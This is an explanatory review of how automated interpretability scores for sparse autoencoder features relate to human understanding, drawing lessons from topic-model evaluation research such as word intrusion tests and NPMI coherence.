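# Automated interpretability scores and human understanding: topic models, neurons and sparse autoencoder features

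## Topics, features and three ways to judge them

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe what a small part of another neural network responds to, and to grade that description with a number called the automated interpretability score. The part may be a neuron, which is a single unit of the original network, or a feature, which a second network has learned to pick out of the original's activity. Researchers use the score to compare methods and to decide which descriptions to believe, and for most features no person ever checks the result. Topic modelling, an older branch of text analysis, also produces units that nobody defined in advance, and its practitioners had to find out earlier whether people could make sense of them.

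### A topic and a feature

A topic model describes each document in a collection as a mixture of topics. A topic is a probability distribution over all the words in the vocabulary, but people look only at the few most probable ones. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) shows a topic from a fifty-topic model of New York Times articles whose top words are computer, technology, system, service, site, phone, internet and machine. Most readers would call it "technology", a name the model doesn't supply.

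The simplest topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes an imaginary process for generating documents, which Blei (2012) describes in two stages in *Probabilistic topic models*. The process first draws topic proportions at random for the document. Then, for each word, it draws a topic from those proportions and a word from that topic. To fit the model, an algorithm looks for the topics and proportions that probably produced the observed words. Suppose an article is 70% technology and 30% commerce, and "internet" has probability 0.02 in the first topic and 0.005 in the second. The probability of "internet" at any given position is then 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.005, or 0.0155.

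A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on a language model's activations, the long list of numbers that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. Interpreting single neurons, the individual entries in that list, mostly fails because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A proposed cause is superposition, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

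An SAE tries to undo the overlap. It turns the list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f(x)*, in which only a few entries are above zero, and then rebuilds *x* from those few. Each entry in the long list is a feature, and all of them together make up the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

$$L(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature activations, none of which can be negative, so every bit of activity has a price, and λ sets that price. A higher λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, start from this basic form, though for their own SAEs they penalise the number of active features instead of the sum. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues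 (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, control the number of active features directly.

People can interpret a feature by reading the passages that activate it, much as they interpret a topic by reading its top words. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. One of the features they found activates most strongly in passages such as a fragment stating that "the Golden Gate bridge was protected at all times", a comparison of an object's colour to the bridge's, and a traveller's worry about reaching the bridge before sunset. The researchers named it the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

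In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) connect the two methods formally. They keep LDA's account but apply it to embeddings, lists of numbers that each stand for a whole document or image. In their model, an embedding is the sum of many contributions plus some noise, and each contribution points in the direction of its topic with a random strength. They assume that the contributions are very many and very small, that each topic's direction is fixed, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. With suitable prior probabilities, the most probable strengths for a given embedding are those that minimise squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the strengths, which is the SAE objective above. The first term comes from the noise and the second from the prior on total strength.

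Girrbach and Akata infer that a feature is a theme that helps make up an embedding, rather than a means of steering a model. Their derivation concerns what topic models and SAEs optimise, and people might still find the output of either method unreadable. On text, the language model Phi-4 rated their SAE topics as more coherent than those of eight other models, but they relied on earlier work to assume that such ratings agree with people's.

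### No answer key

A spam filter trains on messages that people have already labelled as spam or not, so its makers can count its mistakes. Topic models and SAEs are unsupervised, meaning they train without such labels. Chang and colleagues note that there is no gold-standard list of topics to compare a model's topics with. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that SAEs need only unlabelled activations, and Templeton and colleagues say they have no gold standard for judging the quality of a dictionary. Without such standards, somebody has to look at the topics or features and decide whether they mean anything.

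For topics this is tedious but possible, since a person can read fifty or a hundred lists of words in an afternoon. It is impractical for SAE dictionaries, which Gao and colleagues argue must be very large because language models learn so many concepts. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest were "dead", meaning that they never activated over a sample of ten million tokens, but nearly 12 million remained. At one minute per feature, a person would need about 195,000 hours to label them, which is nearly a century of full-time work. For comparison, the single annotator in Bricken and colleagues' study made 412 judgments covering 162 features and neurons.

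Language models can explain features and score the explanations for very little money. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of explaining a million features at $200 with its set-up. Scoring explanations costs more than generating them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), generating explanations for 540 features cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45.

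### Fit, stand-ins and people

Both fields judge their models in the same three ways, under different names.

| | Topic models | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | Held-out likelihood, perplexity | Reconstruction error, change in the language model's loss |
| Automatic stand-in for people | Topic coherence (NPMI) | Automated interpretability score |
| Human judgment | Finding the word that does not belong, rating topics | Rating features, predicting where they activate |

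Held-out likelihood is the probability that a topic model gives to documents outside its training set. Perplexity restates it so that lower is better. A perplexity of 1,500 means the model is as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 1,500 equally likely ones. For SAEs, He and colleagues report the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. They also measure how much worse the language model predicts text when the reconstructed activations replace the original ones. A model can score well on any of these measures even if no one can interpret its units. Chang and colleagues observe that likelihood measures do not assess a model's internal representation at all, and Templeton and colleagues call their training loss "only a proxy" for interpretable features.

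An automatic measure is meant to estimate how people would judge a topic or feature. Topic coherence measures how often a topic's top words occur together in a reference corpus, relative to chance. For features, a language model called the explainer reads passages that activate the feature and writes an explanation. A scorer, which may be the same model, then uses the explanation to predict where the feature activates in new text, either token by token or for whole passages. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives a simple version of the score, the share of passages that the scorer classifies correctly, so 12 correct out of 15 is a score of 0.8.

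Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. But people can judge explanations in more or less realistic settings. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three kinds by how closely they match real use. In application-grounded evaluation, people use explanations to do real work, as when doctors make diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation also uses people but gives them a simpler task, so it is cheaper and participants don't need special training. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal proxy instead of people.

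Doshi-Velez and Kim class the topic-model intrusion test as a human-grounded method and a kind of forward simulation, in which a person predicts what a model will do. Automated interpretability scoring is also forward simulation, but a language model makes the predictions instead of a person, which makes the method functionally-grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim think functionally-grounded proxies are most appropriate after experiments with people have validated them. Sparsity is one of their examples, since a researcher who presents a sparser model as more interpretable assumes that experiments with human subjects have already shown that sparser models are easier to interpret. The sparsity penalty, the second term of the SAE objective, depends on the same assumption.

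### What understanding a feature can mean

Someone who reads the passages that most strongly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature sees the common theme at once. Recognizing a common theme is the weakest way to understand a feature, and the easiest.

Predicting where the feature will activate next is harder. Templeton and colleagues report that its weaker activations include other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on their work, makes the stronger claim that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. A reader who knew only the top passages would get most of these cases wrong. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. This is a standard of this second kind, because it covers weak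 activations as well as strong ones. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested people on something close to it in the user studies for *Semantic Regexes*, and found that descriptions in a structured language helped them build accurate mental models of features.

A person may also know what a feature does, meaning how the language model's output changes when the feature is stronger or weaker. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how Claude's answers began to focus on the bridge when the company turned up the bridge feature. At least this one feature can therefore be used to control the model's output, whatever Girrbach and Akata's view implies about features in general. Its effect on the output matches the theme of the inputs that activate it, but the two can differ. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in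 terms of the text that activates it. A person could understand that feature's effect well and still predict its activations badly.

SAE training does not ensure that a feature's effects match the inputs that activate it, because the objective depends only on the activations and not on what the language model does with them. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested effects separately. They found, for example, that a feature that activates on Arabic script also raises the probability that the next token is Arabic. This issue hardly arises for topic models, because a topic is part of a description of documents and no larger network uses it to produce anything.

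### Reading the numbers

The Arabic-script feature also serves to explain some statistical terms. Take "text in Arabic script" as its explanation. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the explanation: Bricken and colleagues found that 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active are in Arabic script, although such tokens make up only 0.13% of the training text. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the explanation that activate the feature. If the feature activated on 60 out of 100 Arabic tokens, the explanation's precision would be 0.6. In reality too the feature misses some Arabic tokens, among them several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different feature activates. (Anyone who asks instead how well the feature detects Arabic has to swap the two words.)

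Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. If a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 5 and 10 and a scorer predicts 0, 0, 1 and 2, the Pearson correlation is 1, because differences in scale don't affect it. Spearman correlation compares only the rank order. Bricken and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of 0.74 between the activity of the Arabic feature and an automatic test for Arabic script.

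AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) applies when a scorer gives each passage a confidence value. It is the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. Suppose two activating passages get 0.9 and 0.4, and two inactive ones get 0.6 and 0.1. The activating passage has the higher value in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5.

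These measures can give different impressions of the same data. In *C2R* (2026), a language model judge matched people's answers 97.3% of the time, while its correlation with them was 0.74. Agreement can be high just because most answers are the same. If only three passages in a hundred activate a feature, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right 97 times.

A reliable measurement gives the same result when it should. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of interpretations of 40 features, and their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865. They agreed on only 70% of the features when assigning one of three labels to the relation between a feature's inputs and its outputs. Automated scores have reliability problems too, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) traces most of their variance to choices in the scoring pipeline.

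A measurement is valid if it captures what it is meant to capture, and a reliable measurement can still be invalid. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with several unrelated meanings seem to have just one if a person looks only at their strongest activations. Two annotators who saw only those activations could agree that each of these neurons has a single meaning, when in fact it has several.

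## Topic models that predicted better and made less sense

Before 2009, researchers usually compared topic models by held-out likelihood and then printed a few topics that looked sensible. It was unclear whether people could understand the rest. Chang and colleagues measured this with two tasks in which people look for something that doesn't belong. They found that models with better likelihood often had topics that made less sense to people.

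### Three models and two collections

They compared three kinds of topic model, which differ in what they assume about each document's topic proportions. LDA draws the proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes them nearly independent, so knowing an article's share of medicine barely helps predict its share of insurance. The correlated topic model (CTM) draws one number per topic from a normal distribution, then exponentiates the numbers and scales them to add up to one. Because the draws can be correlated, CTM can learn that medicine and insurance tend to appear together. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI), the oldest of the three, makes no assumption about where the proportions come from and estimates a separate set for every document, so its number of parameters grows with the collection.

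Chang and colleagues fitted each model with 50, 100 and 150 topics, separately on 8,447 New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles, for a total of eighteen fitted models. They removed proper nouns because people in early trials had needed too much encyclopaedic knowledge to do the tasks. They trained on 80% of the documents and kept the rest for measuring likelihood. For each held-out document, they estimated the topic proportions and calculated every word's probability with the same sum over topics that gave 0.0155 for "internet" in the earlier example.

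The likelihood depends only on each word's total probability in a document, and very different topics can give the same total. Suppose a document is half topic A and half topic B. If "dog" has probability 0.02 in A and 0 in B, and "tax" has 0 in A and 0.02 in B, each word gets 0.01 overall. If both words have probability 0.01 in both topics, each still gets 0.01, although a reader would find the first pair of topics much clearer. The first pair would give a higher likelihood to a document about dogs alone, so the topics do affect the likelihood, but only through their predictions.

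### Word intrusion

The word intrusion task tests whether a topic's top words make sense together. To build a question, Chang and colleagues picked a topic at random and took its five most probable words, such as dog, cat, horse, pig and cow. They then added an intruder, such as apple. The intruder needed a low probability in the topic, so that it was unlikely to share the topic's theme, and a high probability in some other topic, because people might otherwise have rejected it just for being rare. The researchers then shuffled the six words and asked people which one did not belong.

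Most people choose apple, since all the others are animals. Faced with car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, they can only guess.

The people were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, which had ten questions and paid 7 to 15 cents. After answering, workers could see the "correct" answer, presented as if it were another user's. This made the task more fun, and in small experiments it did not bias the answers.

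Model precision is the share of workers who find the intruder. For topic *k* of model *m*, it is

$$\mathrm{MP}^m_k = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\left(i^m_{k,s} = \omega^m_k\right)$$

where *S* is the number of workers, $\omega^m_k$ is the intruder and $i^m_{k,s}$ is the word that worker *s* chose. The term in the sum is 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. If seven of eight workers choose apple, the precision is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing among six words would give about 0.167 on average.

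One topic in the fifty-topic LDA model of the Times included committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, but it was one of the topic's own words. At most one worker can have found the real intruder, so the precision was at most 1/8, which is worse than guessing. Yet these workers were clearly not guessing, because almost all of them chose the same word. Precision can thus be as low for a topic with one stray word as for a topic with no theme.

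Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, found more such cases when they asked other workers to rate the same topics on a three-point scale, without intruders. One Wikipedia topic appeared in the intrusion task as business, company, corporation, cluster, loch and shareholder. Its rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.94, but its precision was only 0.25 because people wrongly chose "loch". A bad topic can also score well on the task. Everyone found the intruder among digital, clown, friend, love, mother and wife, although the topic's rating was only 0.17. An intruder picked at random sometimes fits the topic by accident, as "singer" did among composer, jazz, music, opera and piano.

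The correlation between ratings and precision was about 0.65 across single topics. It rose to at least 0.9 on both collections when Lau and colleagues averaged both measures over each model's topics before correlating them. Word intrusion is therefore a much better guide to a whole model than to any one topic.

Researchers still use the task. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to philosophy students, using topics from eight philosophy of science journals. They matched the intruder's frequency in the collection to that of the topic's top words, so that students couldn't identify it by how rare or common it was. Interpretability researchers have also adapted intruder tests to features.

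### Topic intrusion

A model with coherent topics may still attach them to the wrong documents. To test for this, Chang and colleagues showed workers a document's title and opening with four topics, each listed as its eight most probable words. Three were the topics that the model had given the largest shares of the document. The fourth, the intruder, was picked at random from the topics with small shares. Workers had to choose the topic that did not belong. They saw only the first 500 characters of the document, according to Chang and colleagues' conference slides, but news stories and encyclopaedia articles tend to begin with a summary.

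The measure for this task, topic log odds, takes account of how bad a mistake is. For document *d* and model *m*, it is

$$\mathrm{TLO}^m_d = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \left( \log \hat{\theta}^m_{d,j_*} - \log \hat{\theta}^m_{d,j_s} \right)$$

where $j_*$ is the intruder, $j_s$ is the topic that worker *s* chose, and $\hat{\theta}^m_{d,j}$ is the proportion of the document that the model gives to topic *j*. The slides work through a case in which the intruder has a proportion of 0.05. A worker who finds it contributes log(0.05/0.05), which is 0. One who instead chooses a topic with a proportion of 0.15 contributes −1.1, and one who chooses a topic that makes up half the document contributes −2.3. If six workers find the intruder and two make these two mistakes, the document's topic log odds is −3.4/8, or about −0.43. Zero is the best possible value.

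In the fifty-topic LDA model of Wikipedia, the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, ranked near the top for how well people's idea of its subject matched the model's topic proportions. The article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce, ranked near the bottom.

*An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin, 2017) exposed a flaw in topic log odds with a model designed to spread each document almost evenly over 100 topics. Whichever topic a worker chooses then has nearly the same proportion as the intruder, so the log of their ratio is close to zero. On Associated Press news articles, this model scored −0.12, far better than LDA's −0.78, yet people found its intruders only 39% of the time, against 84% for LDA. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that counting correct answers, as in the word task, is safer. The two ways of scoring mostly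 agreed for their four other models, so the flaw probably matters little for LDA, CTM and pLSI.

### Likelihood against people

The table shows the average held-out log likelihood per word. Values closer to zero are better, and the best in each row is in bold.

| Collection | Topics | LDA | CTM | pLSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 50 | **−7.321** | −7.334 | −7.338 |
| New York Times | 100 | −7.276 | **−7.265** | −7.283 |
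| New York Times | 150 | −7.248 | −7.247 | **−7.238** |
| Wikipedia | 50 | **−7.526** | −7.533 | −7.538 |
| Wikipedia | 100 | −7.463 | **−7.439** | −7.475 |
| Wikipedia | 150 | −7.427 | **−7.387** | −7.436 |

CTM has the best log likelihood in three of the six rows. It comes first in five rows on a second measure of prediction, the average rank a model gives to the words that appear in a document. Chang and colleagues call CTM the best predictor overall, followed by LDA.

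The models ranked differently on the human tasks than on likelihood. In the word task, LDA did best in most cases and CTM generally did worst. In the topic task, LDA and pLSI generally beat CTM. The contrast is sharpest on Wikipedia with 150 topics, where CTM has its largest lead in likelihood (−7.387 against −7.427 for LDA). Someone choosing by likelihood would have picked CTM there and probably ended up with the topics people found hardest to understand.

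Even so, CTM's topics were fairly intelligible. The fitted models had average precisions of roughly 0.65 to 0.8, compared with 0.167 for guessing. Chang and colleagues took their results both as support for using topics to explore document collections and as a warning about likelihood.

They also plotted each model's average precision against its log likelihood, with a regression line for each kind of model. The lines slope downwards, so within one kind of model, the versions that predicted better tended to have less coherent topics. Each line is fitted to only three points, for 50, 100 and 150 topics. As the table shows, adding topics improved the likelihood every time, so the lines can't separate the effect of better prediction from that of having more topics.

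Chang and colleagues offer a different explanation for each part of the pattern:

- CTM looks for correlations between topics, so an intruder may come from a topic closely related to the one on display. "Insurance" would be hard to spot among words about medicine, even if both topics were perfectly clear.
- Models with more topics have finer ones, which may be less useful to people.
- pLSI's precision fell as the number of topics rose. It may have been overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training documents, and this might harm interpretability as well as prediction.

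CTM's correlated topics may have made the word intrusion task somewhat harder, but they are unlikely to account for most of the difference in precision between CTM and the other models. Lau and colleagues collected ratings from people who saw no intruders, yet the average ratings agreed closely with the average precisions across the nine models on each collection.

Ambiguous words may also have contributed. Precision tended to be lower for topics whose words have more senses in WordNet, a lexical database, but the correlation was weak (−0.235).

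### How far the result reaches

The gaps in likelihood are small. The largest in any row of the table is 0.048, between CTM and pLSI on Wikipedia with 150 topics. Assuming natural logarithms, CTM gave the words of the held-out documents a probability about 5% higher on average than pLSI did. For the Times with 150 topics, the three models' average probabilities differ by less than 1%. The experiment shows that small gains in likelihood do not predict coherence. A model that predicted text very badly might well have had worse topics too, but Chang and colleagues did not include one.

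Likelihood and human judgments sometimes agreed. With 50 topics, LDA had the best likelihood on both collections, and it also usually did best in the word task.

The topic task supports the downward trend less than the word task does. As the number of topics and the predictive likelihood rose, agreement between the model and people about which topics fit a document, measured by topic log odds, hardly changed for LDA and pLSI. It fell only for CTM.

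Chang and colleagues also compared only three kinds of model. They fitted LDA and CTM with the same type of approximate algorithm and used one setting for LDA's prior. In their slides, they list the influence of such choices as future work, along with the shape of the curve that relates likelihood to interpretability. Bhatia and colleagues later repeated the topic task with another implementation of LDA. On the Associated Press articles, people found the intruder 84% of the time for LDA and 64% for CTM, which fits the earlier ranking. On the British National Corpus, a mixture of books, journals, letters and pamphlets, they found it 66% of the time for both models. CTM's disadvantage with people may therefore depend on the documents or on how the models are fitted.

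The number of workers limits how well the study can measure small differences. According to the slides, eight workers judged each of 50 topics and 100 documents for every fitted model, which comes to 7,200 answers in the word task and 14,400 in the topic task. (Lau and colleagues, who reused the data, count twice as many topics.) With eight workers, precision can only change in steps of 0.125. When Lau and colleagues collected more answers for 600 of the topics and split the workers at random into two groups, the two groups' precisions had a correlation of about 0.75. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, judged eight workers per topic too few to compare models reliably and asked for at least fifteen. Chang and colleagues also gave no significance tests for the differences between models, so any single comparison in their study is uncertain.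 The overall pattern is more reliable, because CTM did poorly in both tasks and on both collections.

Later papers differ in how strongly they state Chang and colleagues' finding. Bhatia and colleagues write that perplexity correlates poorly with human assessment, while Lau and colleagues write that the correlation is negative. Prouteau and colleagues write that models optimised for likelihood are less interpretable, but all three kinds of model that Chang and colleagues tested learn by fitting the text, so they had no models optimised for anything else to compare them with. Chang and colleagues themselves call the correlation negative in their discussion, but in their abstract they write only that models with better likelihood "may infer less semantically meaningful topics".

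The abstract's wording is safer. In these experiments, models with higher likelihood did not reliably have more coherent topics, and sometimes had less coherent ones, so likelihood can't substitute for asking people. The experiments don't show that better prediction always makes topics harder to understand, or that a researcher could get clearer topics by making a model predict worse.

Chang and colleagues advised developers to evaluate topic models by how well they perform in real tasks instead of optimising likelihood. They also suggested that a computational proxy for human judgments might let developers train models for interpretability directly.

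## Topic coherence as a substitute for human judges

Within a year of Chang and colleagues' experiment, researchers had an automatic substitute for human judgments of topics. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) collected people's ratings of topics and looked for a score that agreed with those ratings. Such coherence scores replaced likelihood as the usual way to compare topic models. Researchers eventually used them instead of asking people, even for new kinds of topic model on which nobody had tested the scores.

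### Counting words that occur together

Newman and colleagues asked people to rate, on a three-point scale, how well a topic's ten most probable words belonged together. They then tried to predict the ratings with measures of word relatedness based on WordNet, the Google search engine and Wikipedia. The best measure was a simple count of how often two of the topic's words occur near each other in Wikipedia. It agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Measures based on Google gave strong but less consistent results, and those based on WordNet gave patchy ones.

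To compute such a score, a program slides a window, often ten words wide, along a large reference corpus. It records the share of windows that contain each word, *P(a)* and *P(b)*, and the share that contain both, *P(a,b)*. If the two words occurred independently, *P(a,b)* would equal *P(a)* × *P(b)*. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio of *P(a,b)* to *P(a)* × *P(b)*, so it is zero when the words are independent and positive when they appear together more often than they would by chance.

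PMI tends to be higher for rare words. Lau and colleagues therefore introduced a normalised version, NPMI, to the scoring of topics:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

NPMI is 1 for two words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur independently and −1 for words that never occur together. A topic's coherence is the sum of the NPMI values for all pairs of its top words (45 pairs for ten words). Dividing the sum by the number of pairs keeps it between −1 and 1.

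Suppose "hospital" and "patient" each occur in 1% of windows, and half of the windows containing one also contain the other. Then *P(a,b)* is 0.005, which is 50 times the 0.0001 expected by chance. With natural logarithms, NPMI is 3.91/5.30, or about 0.74. Now suppose two rarer words, "basidia" and "hyphae" (parts of fungi), each occur in 0.01% of windows, and half of the windows containing one again contain the other. Then *P(a,b)* is 0.00005, which is 5,000 times the value expected by chance, and NPMI is 8.52/9.90, or about 0.86.

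In both pairs, the words share half their windows, so the rare pair scores higher only because its words are rarer. "Hospital" and "patient" would have to share about 71% of their windows to match its score of 0.86. Normalising shrinks the advantage of rare words but doesn't remove it. Without normalising, PMI more than doubles from the common pair to the rare one, from 3.91 to 8.52.

Mimno and colleagues proposed a different score in 2011. According to Lau and colleagues, it uses the logarithm of *P(a,b)*/*P(a)*, the chance of finding word *b* where word *a* occurs, with counts taken from the documents used to fit the topic model. Both pairs in the example would get the same value, log 0.5, regardless of how rare their words are.

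### The evidence for NPMI

Lau and colleagues tested these scores against the ratings they had collected for Chang and colleagues' topics. Across the nine models fitted to each collection, a model's average NPMI correlated with its average rating at between 0.84 and 0.98, depending on the collection and the reference corpus. Plain PMI did about as well on the news topics, but its correlation was only 0.49 on the Wikipedia topics when its counts also came from Wikipedia.

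PMI's bias towards rare words explains this poor result. People gave the top rating to both a biology topic (cell, hormone, insulin, muscle, receptor) and a music topic (album, band, music, release, song). On a scale from 0 to 1, PMI was 0.61 for the biology topic but only 0.37 for the music topic, whose words are far more common. NPMI was nearly equal for the two, at 0.59 and 0.56.

For single topics, NPMI's correlation with the ratings was lower, between 0.64 and 0.74, but still above the correlation of about 0.63 between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's. NPMI did less well as a substitute for word intrusion. Its correlation with the share of workers who found the intruder was between 0.56 and 0.63, below the correlation of about 0.75 between two groups of workers. Mimno's score did well for whole models, but its correlation with the ratings of single topics was only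 0.45 to 0.58, so leaving word rarity out of the score did not make it more accurate than NPMI.

NPMI became the standard measure on this evidence. The evidence was good within its scope, but it covered only three kinds of topic model, all in use by 2009, and two collections of general-interest text. The highest correlations were also each calculated from nine data points. Whole models are easier to rank than single topics because averaging over 50 to 150 topics cancels much of the error in the individual scores.

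### Neural topic models

Later topic models used neural networks and often word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Hoyle and colleagues examined forty papers from 2015 to 2021 that introduced such models and claimed to produce more coherent topics than earlier models. None of them included a systematic human evaluation.

The automatic evaluations were also hard to interpret. NPMI was the most popular measure, used in 26 papers, but only ten papers named the reference corpus they used to compute coherence. Several counted two words as occurring together if they appeared anywhere in the same document, a setting that no one had checked against human judgments. Only five papers tuned all of the models they compared, so a new model might have scored higher just because it was tuned more carefully.

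Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing experiment, comparing LDA with two neural models. D-VAE is fairly similar to LDA in structure, while the Embedded Topic Model (ETM) relies on word embeddings. They fitted each model to Wikipedia articles and to New York Times articles with 164 settings, and kept the version with the highest NPMI. This gave fifty topics per model and collection, or 300 in all. Crowdworkers rated the topics on a three-point scale and did the word intrusion task, with at least fifteen workers per topic for each task.

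D-VAE clearly had the highest NPMI, with LDA a clear second. On Wikipedia, for example, the average over each topic's top five words was 0.256 for D-VAE and 0.156 for LDA. Human judgments showed no such gap. The models' average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3, and workers found between 70% and 80% of the intruders. LDA did somewhat better on ratings, and D-VAE did somewhat better on word intrusion.

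For single topics, NPMI's Spearman correlation with human scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.48. The lowest values came from a small held-out reference corpus, and without that corpus the range was 0.27 to 0.48. The correlations were likely to be somewhat lower than Lau's, because the researchers had chosen every model for its high NPMI, and a correlation tends to fall when the scores vary less. But the topics still differed enough for people to agree about them, and a worker's scores correlated with the other workers' at 0.75 on average.

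To estimate how often a higher coherence score wrongly suggests that one model is better than another, Hoyle and colleagues drew two random sets of fifty topics from the 150 for a collection and treated them as the output of two models. They tested whether the sets differed significantly in coherence and in human scores, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The false discovery rate is the share of significant differences in coherence for which the human scores showed no meaningful difference in the same direction. For NPMI it was between 31% and 48%. The lowest rate for any measure and corpus was 19%, for C_v, a related measure that describes each top word by its NPMI with the topic's other top words and then compares these descriptions. When two sets did not differ significantly in NPMI, their human scores still did at least 47% of the time.

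Unfamiliar words account for part of the mismatch. Workers said they knew most of a topic's words over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM, but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE. Topics with higher coherence scores tended to have words that fewer people knew (a correlation of −0.29), as one would expect from a formula that favours rare words. One D-VAE topic consisted of spore, basidia, spores, mycologist and hyphae. Its NPMI of 0.456 was higher than any LDA topic's from the same collection. People who knew the words gave it an average rating of 2.6, while those who didn't gave it 2.1.

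Unfamiliar words can't fully explain why the workers' judgments differed from the NPMI scores. The workers may have judged such topics wrongly, since a mycologist would find this one clear. When Hoyle and colleagues dropped the answers of people who did not know the words, D-VAE's scores rose substantially and the correlations improved, to 0.59 at best, but the lowest false discovery rate fell only to 16%.

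Two topics from the Times show how much NPMI and human ratings can differ. A D-VAE topic containing inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr, 9mo, nyse, outst and dec had an NPMI of 0.56 but an average rating of only 1.60. These are abbreviations from company earnings reports, which the newspaper printed in a fixed format, so they nearly always occur together. An LDA topic that began with city, mayor, state, new_york and new_york_city had an NPMI of 0.09, but people rated it 2.53 and every worker found the intruder. Its words are so common that they appear alongside many different words, and Hoyle and colleagues suggest that related words may not often fall within the same ten-word window.

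They distrusted coherence scores for neural models partly because word embeddings hold much the same information as a table of PMI values. A model that uses embeddings could therefore find topics with high NPMI without describing the documents well. Their experiment gives this idea little support, because ETM, which is built on embeddings, had the lowest NPMI of the three models.

### Specialist collections

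The measure can also fail when an old model is used on a new kind of text. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, studied tweets about Australian politics, which are short and full of slang. They fitted LDA and MetaLDA, a model designed for short texts, with between 10 and 200 topics. Four people who knew the subject had to name each topic, as a social scientist would, or say that they couldn't, rather than rate topics or look for intruders. They did this for the models with up to 60 topics and gave 3,120 answers.

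Doogan and Buntine found no significant correlation between any of the coherence measures they tried, including NPMI, and the number of experts who could name a topic. Each comparison covered 130 topics, so a correlation of about 0.4, which Hoyle and colleagues often found, should have been detectable. Coherence also didn't predict whether the experts chose the same name. The experts could not interpret the LDA topic "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", although it had the ninth-highest NPMI out of sixty. Seven of its ten words are colours or things often described by their colour, which may be enough to make them occur together in Wikipedia.

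A topic's words can also be clear but misleading. The experts named one topic "Gun control" because its top words included law, bill, gun, control and freedom. Two experts who read the tweets most typical of that topic named it "Foreign Interference Act". The words had a positive NPMI of 0.073, and no score computed from the words alone could have revealed the mistake.

Doogan and Buntine also found that the way they averaged NPMI changed which model scored higher. MetaLDA had significantly higher NPMI than LDA when they averaged over the most coherent fifth or half of each model's topics, but LDA had higher NPMI when they averaged over all of them. The best number of topics also depended on the measure. When they took the counts from Australian news articles, NPMI did predict how well words and tweets matched for the top quarter of LDA topics (a correlation of 0.825), but not for MetaLDA.

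In March 2026 Prouteau and colleagues reported a similar mismatch for philosophy of science. They fitted six kinds of topic model to 16,917 journal articles, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, and measured coherence with C_v. Top2Vec groups documents by their embeddings and describes each group by the words closest to its centre. It had the highest coherence at all three topic counts (0.72 to 0.80), but the philosophy students who did the word intrusion task found only 69% of its intruders, the worst result of the six. BERTopic also groups documents by their embeddings but describes each group by its most distinctive words. It had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the best intrusion result, 90%.

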